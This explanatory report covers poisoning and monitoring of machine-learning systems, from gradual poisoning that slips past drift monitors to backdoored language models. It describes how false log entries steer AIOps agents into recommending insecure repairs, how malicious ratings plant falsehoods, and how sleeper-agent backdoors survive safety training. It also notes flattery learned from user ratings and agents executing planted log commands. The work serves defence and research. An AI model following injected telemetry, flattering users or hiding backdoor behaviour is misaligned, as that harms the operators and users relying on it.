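*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) examines detectors for industrial plants, where an attacker might report a low water level to make a full tank overflow. The detector retrains only on data that caused no alert, so every poisoned reading has to pass as normal. The attacker can still approach his goal in steps, though he has to inject data repeatedly if he doesn't know when the detector retrains. The detector raises an alarm only if its prediction error stays above a threshold throughout a window of consecutive readings, so a brief return below the threshold prevents the alarm.

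*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), however, offers evidence that detectors built on continually retrained autoencoders can be fairly robust to poisoning. Slow poisoning succeeds only if small, acceptable steps lead to the attacker's goal, and in some systems they may not.

A monitor that checks only the latest change can miss a large change made gradually. Suppose the payments company raises an alert if the number of payments with some feature changes by more than 10% from one month to the next. An attacker who increases it by 9% a month never triggers an alert, but the number doubles in about eight months and is 2.8 times as high after a year. A comparison with a fixed copy from the first month would show a 19% increase after two months. It would also raise alerts about legitimate growth, so someone would have to find out which customers caused the increase.

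The agencies' rule is still useful for deciding what to investigate first. A sudden drop in accuracy or a jump in blocked payments needs a quick response whether an attacker or a software fault caused it. Alerts for abrupt changes also force a careful attacker to spread the poisoning over weeks or months, during which he has to keep his access and may be caught in some other way. But an operator shouldn't close an investigation just because a change was gradual. An abrupt change also may not stand out if an attacker injects poison when customers' behaviour is already changing, for instance during a holiday sale.

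### When a language model's answer is plausible

Whether an automated evaluator can notice poisoning in a language model's answers depends on what the attacker planted. If a trigger produces gibberish, even a simple relevance score should drop, and a language check would catch a sudden switch to German. But to flag a well-written recommendation of a fraudulent website, the evaluator would have to check the website itself.

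False statements are also hard to detect. Rao and colleagues report that evaluators often cannot reliably tell whether a model's output is correct without high-quality reference answers. An operator can write reference answers for a fixed set of test questions, but these reveal a backdoor only if one of the questions contains the trigger. Live questions usually have no reference answers.

Even a fairly good evaluator would struggle to catch rare harmful answers. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a month, ten of which are harmful answers to requests containing the trigger. The evaluator checks every answer and flags half of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones. That makes about 10,005 flagged answers, five of them harmful, so a person reviewing them would have to read about 2,000 for each harmful one. If the operator looks only at the average score, the ten harmful answers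 make no visible difference.

Operators have something more definite to check when an agent runs commands. Software setup can legitimately involve downloading and running a program, so an evaluator that checks whether a command suits the request may approve a malicious one. A rule that allows downloads only from approved servers applies however plausible the command looks. It would stop the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted if the attacker's server was not on the list, but it would not stop an agent from writing a subtle flaw into a program.

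## Can the monitoring itself be attacked?

Outsiders write part of the telemetry that operators rely on. When a visitor to a website asks for a page that doesn't exist, or tries to log in under a name nobody has registered, the error log usually records what he typed. An attacker can use this to put text of his choice in front of any person or program that reads the log. He may also be able to get data he planted in the monitoring system into the next training set, or break into the monitoring software.

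### False explanations in the logs

Some companies now use language-model agents to deal with faults in their computer systems, a practice known as AIOps (AI for IT operations). When an alert fires, the agent looks for the cause in the logs, metrics and traces, then either recommends a repair to an engineer or carries it out. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) showed that an outsider can often decide what the repair will be.

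The attacker has no special access and doesn't know which model the agent uses, how the company has set it up, or which inputs are logged. He uses a program that lists the addresses and input fields on the public website and then sends requests that are bound to fail, such as a request to follow a user who doesn't exist. The program puts the attacker's message in every field it can safely change, since any of them might be logged. On a test social network, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry records containing the message.

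The message gives a plausible but false cause for the errors and recommends a repair that would make the system easier to attack. The failed requests can also set off the alert that starts the agent, which took more than 100 errors within a minute in the main experiments. The agent then finds a real surge of errors and an apparent explanation for it in the same logs.

Standard prompt injections are often instructions to abandon the task, whereas here the agent continues with its task and follows bad advice. The researchers also tried ten standard injections, three times each, in the setting easiest for the attacker. None worked, and the agent recognised about half of them as malicious. Among prompt-injection detectors, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the false explanations, and a research detector called DataSentinel caught 15%.

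The main experiments used three test applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking system), two agent designs and two OpenAI models. The attacker tried to get the agent to install software from a source he controlled, return a program to a version with a known flaw, or weaken a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials.

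The attack's success rate varied most by application, at 97% on the social network, 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel system. In the hotel system, an outsider could influence only the traces, which stored web addresses in an encoded form that garbled the message. (The paper's breakdown of failures lists 13 for the hotel system, but a success rate of 82% in 60 trials implies 11.) The attack succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% against the newer GPT-4.1.

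A trial counted as a success if another language model judged that the agent had proposed the attacker's repair. The researchers checked 20 of these judgements by hand and found no mistakes. The 90% therefore measures how often agents proposed the repair, not how often an attacker would take over a system, because an engineer who has to approve repairs may reject a bad one. But the agents sometimes made a false explanation more convincing by adding true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact version of the server software. Both models date from 2024 or 2025, and current models may be harder to fool.

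Two other studies found similar weaknesses. *LogJack* (2026) planted instructions in cloud logs and gave them to agents that diagnose software faults. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, carried out the planted commands word for word in 86.2% of trials in which it was allowed to act. Input filters from Amazon, Google and Microsoft missed the instructions because of the way logs are formatted. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on security logs under 48 conditions. Direct orders failed when the model was classifying log entries, but misleading context and attempts to make it adopt a different role remained practical attacks. The model was most vulnerable when summarising logs, and some attacks worked despite all four defences tested.

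Like other forms of prompt injection, these attacks mislead a model in use without retraining it, so they are not data poisoning. Engineers only have to delete the false log entries and undo any repairs the agent has already made.

### Filtering what the agent reads

Recording events more accurately would not help. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that when a cloud provider accurately records the file names users choose, it also passes any text in those names to every program that reads the log. Pasquini and colleagues therefore propose AIOpsShield, a filter between the stored telemetry and the agent.

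Before the agent goes into service, the defender runs the attacker's program on his own application, with a harmless marker in place of the false explanation. He then searches all the telemetry for the marker to find which fields an outsider can fill. For each type of record, a language model writes a template that identifies those fields. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates.

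When the agent later requests telemetry, the filter replaces the outsider's text with a placeholder, such as "User#12" for a user name. The same text always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see that one user caused 50 errors. The original logs remain unchanged for human investigators.

None of the attacks worked when the researchers repeated them with the filter in place. But the researchers used the same program to find entry points for both the attack and the defence, so the filter was likely to cover the ones the attack would try. The result is good evidence that replacing the text stops the attack at known entry points, but weaker evidence that a defender will find them all. A defender can also inspect the application's code, though, which an outsider usually can't. The researchers acknowledge that the filter may fail on records without a regular structure and doesn't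 protect against an attacker who can tamper with the agent's tools.

In a test on genuine faults, an agent using GPT-4.1 completed 18 of 36 runs without the filter and 17 with it. These runs covered only two kinds of fault, a wrongly configured network port and a missing database user, and diagnosing them doesn't require knowing what a customer typed. If the payments company's software crashed whenever a customer's name contained an apostrophe, an agent that saw only "Customer#12" might never find the cause, and an engineer would have to look at the original log.

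### When an alarm selects the training data

False telemetry has a more lasting effect if it gets into a training set. This could happen, for example, if a company saves its agent's past repairs and uses them for fine-tuning. In malware detection, the monitoring system itself may select the new training data.

The set-up that Yang and colleagues attacked retrains on the files that its drift detector rates as most unusual. These are the most useful files to label and learn from, because a malware classifier is most likely to be wrong about files unlike those it was trained on.

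The attacker wants the current detector to flag his harmless files, because that gets them into the training set, but he wants the retrained detector to ignore malware with the same trigger. In this design, an alarm can therefore help clean-label poisoning succeed.

The payments company would take the same risk if its analysts labelled the 500 oddest payments each month and added them to the training table. A criminal could make odd purchases with his delivery code and pay for them honestly, and the analysts would label them legitimate. These purchases could also do more damage than ordinary ones, because in the simple classifier described earlier, a legitimate purchase with a fraud probability of 0.5 lowers the code's weight 50 times as much as one with a probability of 0.01.

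### Two detectors that disagree about what is unusual

Yang and colleagues tested two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent. CADE is the detector with the autoencoder described earlier, which it trains to keep files of the same class close together and the two classes far apart. For each class *i*, harmless or malicious, it then calculates

A(i) = |d(i) − m(i)| / (b × m(i))

where d(i) is the new file's distance from the centre of the class, m(i) is the median distance for training files in that class, and b is a constant. CADE uses the lower of the two scores, so it flags a file only if the file fits neither class well.

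Transcendent draws a boundary between harmless and malicious files and measures how far each file is from it. For each class, it calculates the share of that class's training files that fit the class no better than the new file does. Suppose the classifier labels a file harmless, and the share is 30% for the harmless class and 2% for malware. The file's score is then 0.30 × (1 − 0.02) = 0.294. The files with the lowest scores go to the analysts.

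The researchers used Windows programs from BODMAS and Android apps from AndroZoo. The first training sets had 22,306 Windows files and 45,489 Android files. The attacker knew a tenth of those files and trained his own models on them to design the trigger. On Windows, he could alter only 17 of the 2,381 features the classifier examined, because other changes might break the program. On Android, the researchers let him add any of 16,978 features.

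A trigger that fooled the classifier did not always get past the detector, CADE. In a test without poisoning, the researchers changed Windows malware to make it look harmless. As they allowed larger changes, the success rate of one version of the attack against the classifier rose from 77.7% to 100%. With CADE in place, enlarging an already large change could reduce the attack's overall success, because the file no longer resembled anything in the training data. On Android, some versions did worse when they changed 100 features instead of 50, but improved again when the attacker could choose 200 from a longer list.

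Large changes did not have this drawback against Transcendent. It counts a file far from the boundary on the harmless side as a good fit, even if the file is far from every real harmless file, whereas CADE would flag it. Transcendent was much easier to fool when it used the classifier's internal representation of files instead of an autoencoder's. The researchers explain that the autoencoder is trained to force harmless and malicious files apart, while the classifier is not.

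As described earlier, adding more poison could also backfire against both detectors when they used autoencoders. An attacker who doesn't know which detector he faces may therefore choose too large a change or submit too many files. That makes his task harder, but the operator can't rely on it.

Every file added to the training set was the attacker's, so the experiments don't show how often the detector would select his files over other unusual ones. On Android, he had about 4,100 harmless apps, and the largest test inserted 4,000 of them, so there was hardly any selection. Those 4,000 apps were also almost as many as the 4,103 in the month of new apps used for testing.

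The simplest protection is to decide separately whether to inspect a file and whether to train on it. Analysts can examine every file the detector flags, while the company limits how many files from any one source, or with any one rare feature, it adds to the training set. Excluding all unusual files would be a mistake, because the classifier would never learn about new software.

### Learning from users' ratings

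Chatbot developers also train on data from live use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model built from a million examples of conversations with Meta's AI chatbot. Each example included up to ten turns and recorded whether the user had reacted to the answer with a heart. The researchers raised the share of answers with hearts to 10%, or about 100,000. They did little filtering, partly to avoid introducing unexpected biases, and kept what they call adversarial examples.

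The people who taught Microsoft's Tay to post abuse wrote text that the model learned from, but a user who can only rate answers can also poison a model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up when it picks the false one and a thumbs-down when it picks the true one. Training on these ratings makes the model more likely to produce the false statement. If the prompt also includes a normal question about the subject, the model may give the false answer when someone else asks that question.

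The researchers tested this mainly on Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 2,000 rated answers, 200 of them from the attacker. The table shows how often the model then gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| What the attacker's ratings favoured | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim about an invented animal | 65%, up from 5% | No effect |
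| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | No effect |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

The attack was much better at changing which of two answers the model preferred than at making it state a falsehood in an open-ended answer. For the animal and the financial news, even 2,000 malicious ratings in a set of 5,000 did not affect open-ended answers. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, the model gave the attacker's answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant, probably because the model could already write it and the attack only had to make it more likely to do so.

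In the multiple-choice tests, success depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings. With only 100 among 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model chose the false financial news 73% of the time. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding on poisoned documents. The training method also mattered. The results above come from a method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers, Hillel and colleagues report figures of only 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended ones. These effects look much weaker, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable.

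The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so an operator who relied on such tests would probably have missed the attack. However, the researchers simulated the whole process on small open models and could not test the safeguards of commercial services. Hundreds of ratings from one account on nearly identical prompts would be easy to spot. Limiting how many ratings each account can add to the training set would force the attacker to open more accounts and vary his prompts.

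Ratings can also teach a model bad habits when nobody is trying to attack it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, tended to give favourable ratings to conversations that might weaken their control over their own beliefs or decisions. This could be a problem if developers used the ratings for preference training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a user in real chat logs who praised a model for an answer he got by bypassing its safety rules. He may not have meant to influence later training, but his praise could have the same effect as a malicious rating.

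*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the repeated retraining of commercial chatbots, reports that models built to predict users' reactions were a poor direct target for reinforcement learning. For example, users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or saying good night, so training on thumbs-up ratings encouraged flattery. The developers instead used the predictions only as additional scores when ranking candidate answers. They did this to improve quality, but it should also limit the influence of malicious ratings, because an answer must also do well on other scores.

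### Break-ins through the monitoring software

Monitoring software can hold customers' questions, personal data, the model's answers and the passwords or keys that connect different services. Like the training platforms that IBM's testers entered with stolen credentials, it keeps valuable material in one place. Outsiders or ordinary users could have reached that material through vulnerabilities published in 2026.

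MLflow is an open-source program that tracks machine-learning experiments and records traces. *CVE-2026-2652*, an entry in the public software vulnerability database OSV, describes a flaw that left some MLflow functions without a login check. Anyone who could reach an affected server could insert false traces, start or cancel jobs, and read their results. CrowdSec, a security company that gathers data on attacks, recorded attempts to exploit the flaw on real servers. The developers fixed it in version 3.10.0, but CrowdSec recommends version 3.11.0 where possible because another advisory lists that as the first version confirmed to be safe.

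A second flaw affected MLflow servers that did require a login. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-8147* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, any logged-in user of a version before 3.14.0 could read, change or delete traces from experiments they had no permission to open. An intruder could have used this to destroy evidence. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2657* (2026) adds that such users could attach assessments to other people's traces. If a company used assessments to choose its fine-tuning examples, a user with no access to the training data could influence what went into it. These records do not report that anyone used the flaws to poison a model.

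LangSmith, LangChain's monitoring service, had a flaw in the library that applications use to send it their traces. The library accepted delivery instructions from incoming web requests without checking them. As OSV's *CVE-2026-25528* (2026) explains, an attacker could add their own server to the list of destinations and receive a copy of the traces. LangChain fixed the flaw in version 0.6.3 of the Python library and 0.4.6 of the JavaScript one.

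To protect themselves, some operators had set the library to remove the model's answers before storing a trace. OSV's *CVE-2026-41182* (2026) shows that this failed when a model sent its answer piece by piece, as chatbots usually do. The library removed the finished answer but still stored every piece, so anyone who could read the trace could put the answer back together. Versions 0.7.31 for Python and 0.5.19 for JavaScript fixed the error.

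Langfuse, an open-source monitoring platform, stores the keys its users need to call language models. *CVE-2026-41487* (OSV, 2026) describes a flaw that let an ordinary project member redirect an existing connection to their own server. Langfuse would then send a test request to that server, along with the stored key. Because the attack required a project account, the risk came from insiders and stolen accounts. Langfuse fixed the flaw in version 3.167.0.

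Installing a fixed version prevents further theft but doesn't undo earlier damage. A company that ran an affected version of Langfuse should also replace its keys. One that ran an affected version of MLflow should compare its traces with a separate copy before using them as evidence or training data. Keeping monitoring servers off the public internet would have stopped outsiders from exploiting the missing login check, but not users who already had access.

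Companies can also keep less in the main record. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers, hashes and labels there, with pointers to the full content. The paper recommends this to reduce storage costs, but it would also limit what a thief could get by copying only the main record. Someone who knows that a hash stands for a card number can still recover the number by hashing possible numbers until one matches. Investigators need the full content to look for a trigger, so the company has to keep it somewhere and restrict who can read it.

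## Can poison be found and removed by examining the data or the model?

The payments company has both its training table and its finished classifier, so it can search either one for signs of poisoning. A company that uses someone else's language model usually has, at most, the model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by when defenders apply them. Before training, they can remove suspicious examples. During training, they can limit the influence of any that remain. Afterwards, they can check the model for a backdoor or try to repair it.

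### Filtering out unusual examples

The simplest filters discard examples that don't fit with the rest of the data. One common check compares each example with its nearest neighbours, the examples most similar to it, and flags it if most of those neighbours have a different label. If an intruder relabels 500 fraudulent payments as legitimate and they resemble other fraud, this check can expose them. It won't expose legitimate purchases that a criminal makes with an unusual delivery code, because they look like everyone else's purchases apart from the code.

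For text, a filter can discard documents with high perplexity. This should catch most of Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents, but probably not Hu and colleagues' factual-sounding notes.

Such filters also remove genuine rarities, such as the first cases of a new kind of fraud, whose nearest neighbours may be mostly legitimate.

### Spectral signatures

Poisoned examples that look normal in the raw data may stand out inside a trained network. The network converts each input into a list of numbers, called its internal representation, and bases its answer on that list. A trigger that reliably predicts the attacker's label helps the network fit its training data, so training tends to amplify the trigger's effect on the representation. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to find poisoned images:

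1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, collect the representations of all examples with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction *v* in which these representations vary most. A group of poisoned examples that lies to one side of the clean ones will stretch the data in roughly that direction.
4. Give each example the outlier score τ = ((R − R̄) · v)², where R is its representation and R̄ is the average for its label.
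5. Discard the examples with the highest scores, and train a new network from scratch on the rest.

The defender has to estimate the largest number of poisoned examples a label might contain. The method then discards 1.5 times that number from every label, because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose. In CIFAR-10, which has ten labels with 5,000 training images each, an estimate of 250 means discarding 375 images per label, or 3,750 in total. If the estimate is right and the attacker poisoned only one label, at least 3,500 of the discarded images are clean.

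In one test, 250 mislabelled images made the network classify 99.8% of triggered pictures as horses. The method removed all 250, and the retrained network made this mistake 1% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a network trained on clean data. Another backdoor worked only 74.2% of the time before the removal, and the method missed 57 of its 250 poisoned images. This fits the explanation, since a trigger the network has only partly learned should stand out less. Removing the other 193 still reduced the attack's success rate to 2%. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 92% and 93% in both tests.

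Tran and colleagues also proved that the poisoned examples separate reliably from the clean ones if

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

Here the two μ are the average representations of clean and poisoned examples, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the examples with that label. The averages have to be about 11σ apart if 5% of those examples are poisoned, and about 24σ apart if 1% are. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that every attack it tested on code models succeeded completely at a poison rate of 1%.

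For 200 poisoned payments among nearly 10 million labelled "legitimate", the formula requires a distance of about 550σ. The method can work at smaller distances, but a few hundred examples among millions will rarely determine the direction in which the data varies most.

### Clean labels and varied wording

Spectral signatures are weaker against clean-label poisoning, because a correctly labelled picture already contains other evidence for its label, so training is less likely to amplify the trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on a clean-label attack that used 100 poisoned images. To make detection easier, the researchers specified which class contained the poison and allowed 135 images to be flagged. The method found none of the poisoned images in most tests and almost half in its best result.

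Poisoned text is also hard to find if the examples have little in common. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) describes triggers that consist of a writing style or sentence structure rather than a particular word. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic, and others that require several words in different parts of the prompt. Attackers can also use language-model agents to write trigger phrases that suit their context. In one attack described in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), such phrases evaded detectors based on GPT models.

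Spectral signatures are also harder to apply to pretraining text, because it has no labels. The defender would have to group documents some other way, such as by topic, and poison spread over many topics might not stand out in any of them.

### Reconstructing a trigger

A defender who has only the model can search for an input that sets off the backdoor. Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) does this for image classifiers. For each label, it looks for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign that label to any picture. Getting a classifier to label planes, dogs and ships as birds normally takes a large patch. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, the classifier probably has a backdoor, and the patch is likely to resemble the trigger.

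Searching for a backdoor trigger one label at a time takes only ten searches for a classifier with ten labels. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that such methods struggle with language models, whose vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences, and the defender also doesn't know what response to look for.

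The Microsoft researchers avoided most of this search by exploiting language models' tendency to memorise training data. In their tests, backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. Their scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue the text, using 510 settings for choosing tokens. The outputs often contain whole poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in them.

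Next, it calculates a score for each candidate string *x*:

L(x) = average over test prompts of [γ × L_attn + δ × L_ent + ζ × L_div]

A low score means that the model reacts to the string as it would to a trigger. The three parts measure different signs of this, and γ, δ and ζ set their weights:

- L_attn measures how much the model draws on the string when it processes the rest of the prompt. This is low for a trigger, which a backdoored model processes almost separately.
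- L_ent measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. A backdoor with a fixed response removes nearly all uncertainty.
- L_div measures how probable the model's usual answer remains when the string is in the prompt.

Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and compares the model's answers with and without it. If any candidate changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

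### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The trigger made each model either repeat a hostile sentence or write insecure code. Both behaviours came from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated the hostile sentence (87.8%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

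The 41 models had all learned the same response to the same trigger, so the detection rate is evidence that the scanner works across different models and training methods, but little evidence that it would find different backdoors. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5% of the time. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would be a problem on a site where nearly every model is clean. If ten of 10,000 models were poisoned, the scanner would detect nine of them and raise about 100 false alarms.

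An older method, BAIT, came fairly close to the new scanner. It detected 92% of the backdoors in one model family and 77% in another, compared with 100% and 83% for the new scanner. The BAIT percentages don't work out to whole numbers of models out of the 12 listed for each family, so the comparison is approximate. BAIT assumes that the backdoor produces a fixed response, so the researchers didn't test it on the models that wrote insecure code.

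The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also activate backdoors, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. But the language-switching backdoor planted by Souly and colleagues responded very little to similar-looking triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately train a model to ignore inexact triggers.

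Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, calls the scanner one component of a defence rather than a "silver bullet". The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can access a model only over the internet can't use it. It works best on backdoors that trigger a fixed response. The researchers assumed that the backdoor came from fine-tuning, and nobody has shown that the scanner would find one learned from factual statements in pretraining text, like Hu and colleagues' command-running backdoor.

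### Searching weights and activations

Other methods try to find a trigger without activating the backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, examined the suspect model's stored parameters without running the model. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary, and in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The tests used two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. An attacker who trained against the method could push the trigger out of first place overall, but it still ranked first in at least one of the places scanned in each model. The method also ranks a token first when the model is clean, so a top-ranked token does not by itself establish that a backdoor exists.

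*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that gives a different sort of clue. On a public copy of a Sleeper Agents model, the method's top results were phrases related in meaning to the trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor. For a backdoor that responded to requests placed between two lines of Shakespeare, it found requests disguised as role-play by an archaic character. An investigator would learn roughly where to look but would still have to prove that the model misbehaves.

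Detecting when a backdoor fires may be easier than finding its trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple classifiers trained on models' internal activations detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. Some of these classifiers were trained on general contrasts that did not include the trigger. Operators who run their own models could apply such a classifier to live requests, though most of its alarms could be false if triggers are rare.

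*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal representation of the request resemble that of a harmless one. A classifier trained to recognise harmful requests from these representations could therefore miss one that contains the trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In their proof the attacker trains the model, as in their example of a bank that hires a dishonest company to build a classifier for loan applications.

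The company can build into the classifier a check for a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. It hides the signature in small details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Without the key, the bank has no feasible way to find an application that activates the backdoor, however many it tests. Even if it sees some applications that do, it still can't produce a new one.

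Goldwasser and colleagues' first method works with any model, but only against a bank that can't look inside it. Their second method hides a backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. To distinguish the result from a model without the backdoor, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The researchers proved this for models based on random Fourier features and for random networks with a single hidden layer, but not for the deep networks used in language models.

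Someone who can only poison data has much less control. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted this way would probably be detectable with methods such as spectral signatures. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related result for attackers who influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches a model to recognise triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get an equally good trigger detector. If the backdoor misses at most 5% of triggered inputs and fires on at most 5% of others, the detector's error rate is also at most 5%.

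Kaneko fine-tuned four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to recognise secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list and the attacker used 10,000 triggered examples, the models were 86% to 94% accurate and the defender was 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, neither the models nor the defender did better than guessing.

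A defender rarely has thousands of triggered examples, and the proof doesn't provide them. Kaneko tried generating them with PICCOLO, an older trigger-reconstruction method. This worked reasonably well when the trigger required up to eight strings to all be present, but usually failed with ten. The proof also excludes poison in which the attacker designs the inputs around the secret rule, so it doesn't cover clean-label attacks that do this.

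### Voting among separately trained models

A defender can limit the effect of poison without finding it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into *k* parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A hash function assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself, so inserting or deleting one doesn't move any others. Each insertion or deletion therefore affects only one model and can change at most one vote.

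Suppose the payments company trains 250 models, and 180 of them classify a payment as legitimate while 70 call it fraud. Changing one model's vote takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the loser, so the lead of 110 shrinks by two. After 55 such changes, the result is 125 to 125. The number of insertions and deletions that cannot change the decision is

ρ = ⌊(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2⌋

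The brackets mean rounding down. The value of *t* is 0 if the winner would also win a tie, and 1 if the runner-up would. Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the class with the lower number, so the guarantee covers 55 or 54 changes, depending on how the company numbers its classes. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting the original and inserting a new version, so the guarantee covers 27 altered payments either way.

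The company can calculate from the votes how many insertions and deletions a decision can withstand, even if its table is already poisoned. If the table differs from the clean one by no more than that number, training on the clean one would have led to the same decision. The protection varies from payment to payment, and a decision made by 130 votes to 120 can withstand only four or five changes.

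On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method guaranteed the classification of at least half the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, the number was nine. The *Checkerboard* attack needed 20 poisoned images there, so it falls outside the guarantee. If an attacker can change only labels, a variant of the method raises the CIFAR-10 number to more than 300 changed labels. Each model in that variant learns from all the images but uses only the labels in its own part of the data.

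The main drawback is that each model learns from very little data. At the payments company, each would train on 40,000 payments, about 80 of them fraudulent. Using more models reduces the effect of each poisoned example but makes each model weaker and the votes closer. The company would also have to run all 250 models on every payment and make their training exactly repeatable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that this approach comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if it uses the most data-efficient learning method, but the argument depends on a conjecture that the paper does not prove in general.

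An attack larger than the guarantee covers may still fail. If a criminal added 200 purchases with his delivery code, they would fall into about 138 of the 250 parts, usually one or two to a part. That may be too few to teach each model the code, but the company could no longer be certain that the attack would fail.

Pretraining a language model this way would be impractical. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion parameters and used 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens into 250 parts would leave about 1 billion for each model, which by their rule of 20 tokens per parameter is enough for only 52 million parameters. Combining 250 such models would not make up for the lost ability. Voting also works better for choosing between two labels than for writing text. Many words can reasonably come next in a sentence, so the votes would often be split among them, and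 the guarantee would have to hold for every token in the answer.

### Removing poison from a trained model

The surest remedy is to retrain from scratch on data that predates the attack, provided the company's records identify a clean copy. The payments company retrains every month anyway, so it would mainly lose the use of its newest data. A language-model developer might have to repeat all of pretraining, so it has a strong incentive to repair the existing model instead.

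Normal post-training removes some backdoors but not others. In *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known demonstration of this problem, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors and then tried to remove them with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors resisted all three methods, and adversarial training made them harder to detect. Because the testers had not found the real trigger, their training could teach the models to ignore other prompts while still responding to the trigger.

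Souly and colleagues planted their language-switching backdoor in Pythia using three different mixtures of clean and poisoned data, then continued pretraining on clean text. The attack success rate reached nearly 100% with each mixture, and the clean training lowered it slowly, at different speeds. With one mixture, the rate fell faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps. Three cases are too few to explain the difference, but they show that a defender can't reliably predict from an early decline how much clean training will be needed.

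Specialised training has had better results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that targeted latent adversarial training improved the removal of backdoors when the trigger was unknown. This method brings out a chosen unwanted behaviour by disturbing the model's internal activations rather than by searching for prompts, then trains the model to behave properly despite the disturbance. Defenders still need some idea of the behaviour they want to remove. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* proposes that the defender plant a second backdoor and use it to remove an unknown one that relies on similar internal mechanisms.

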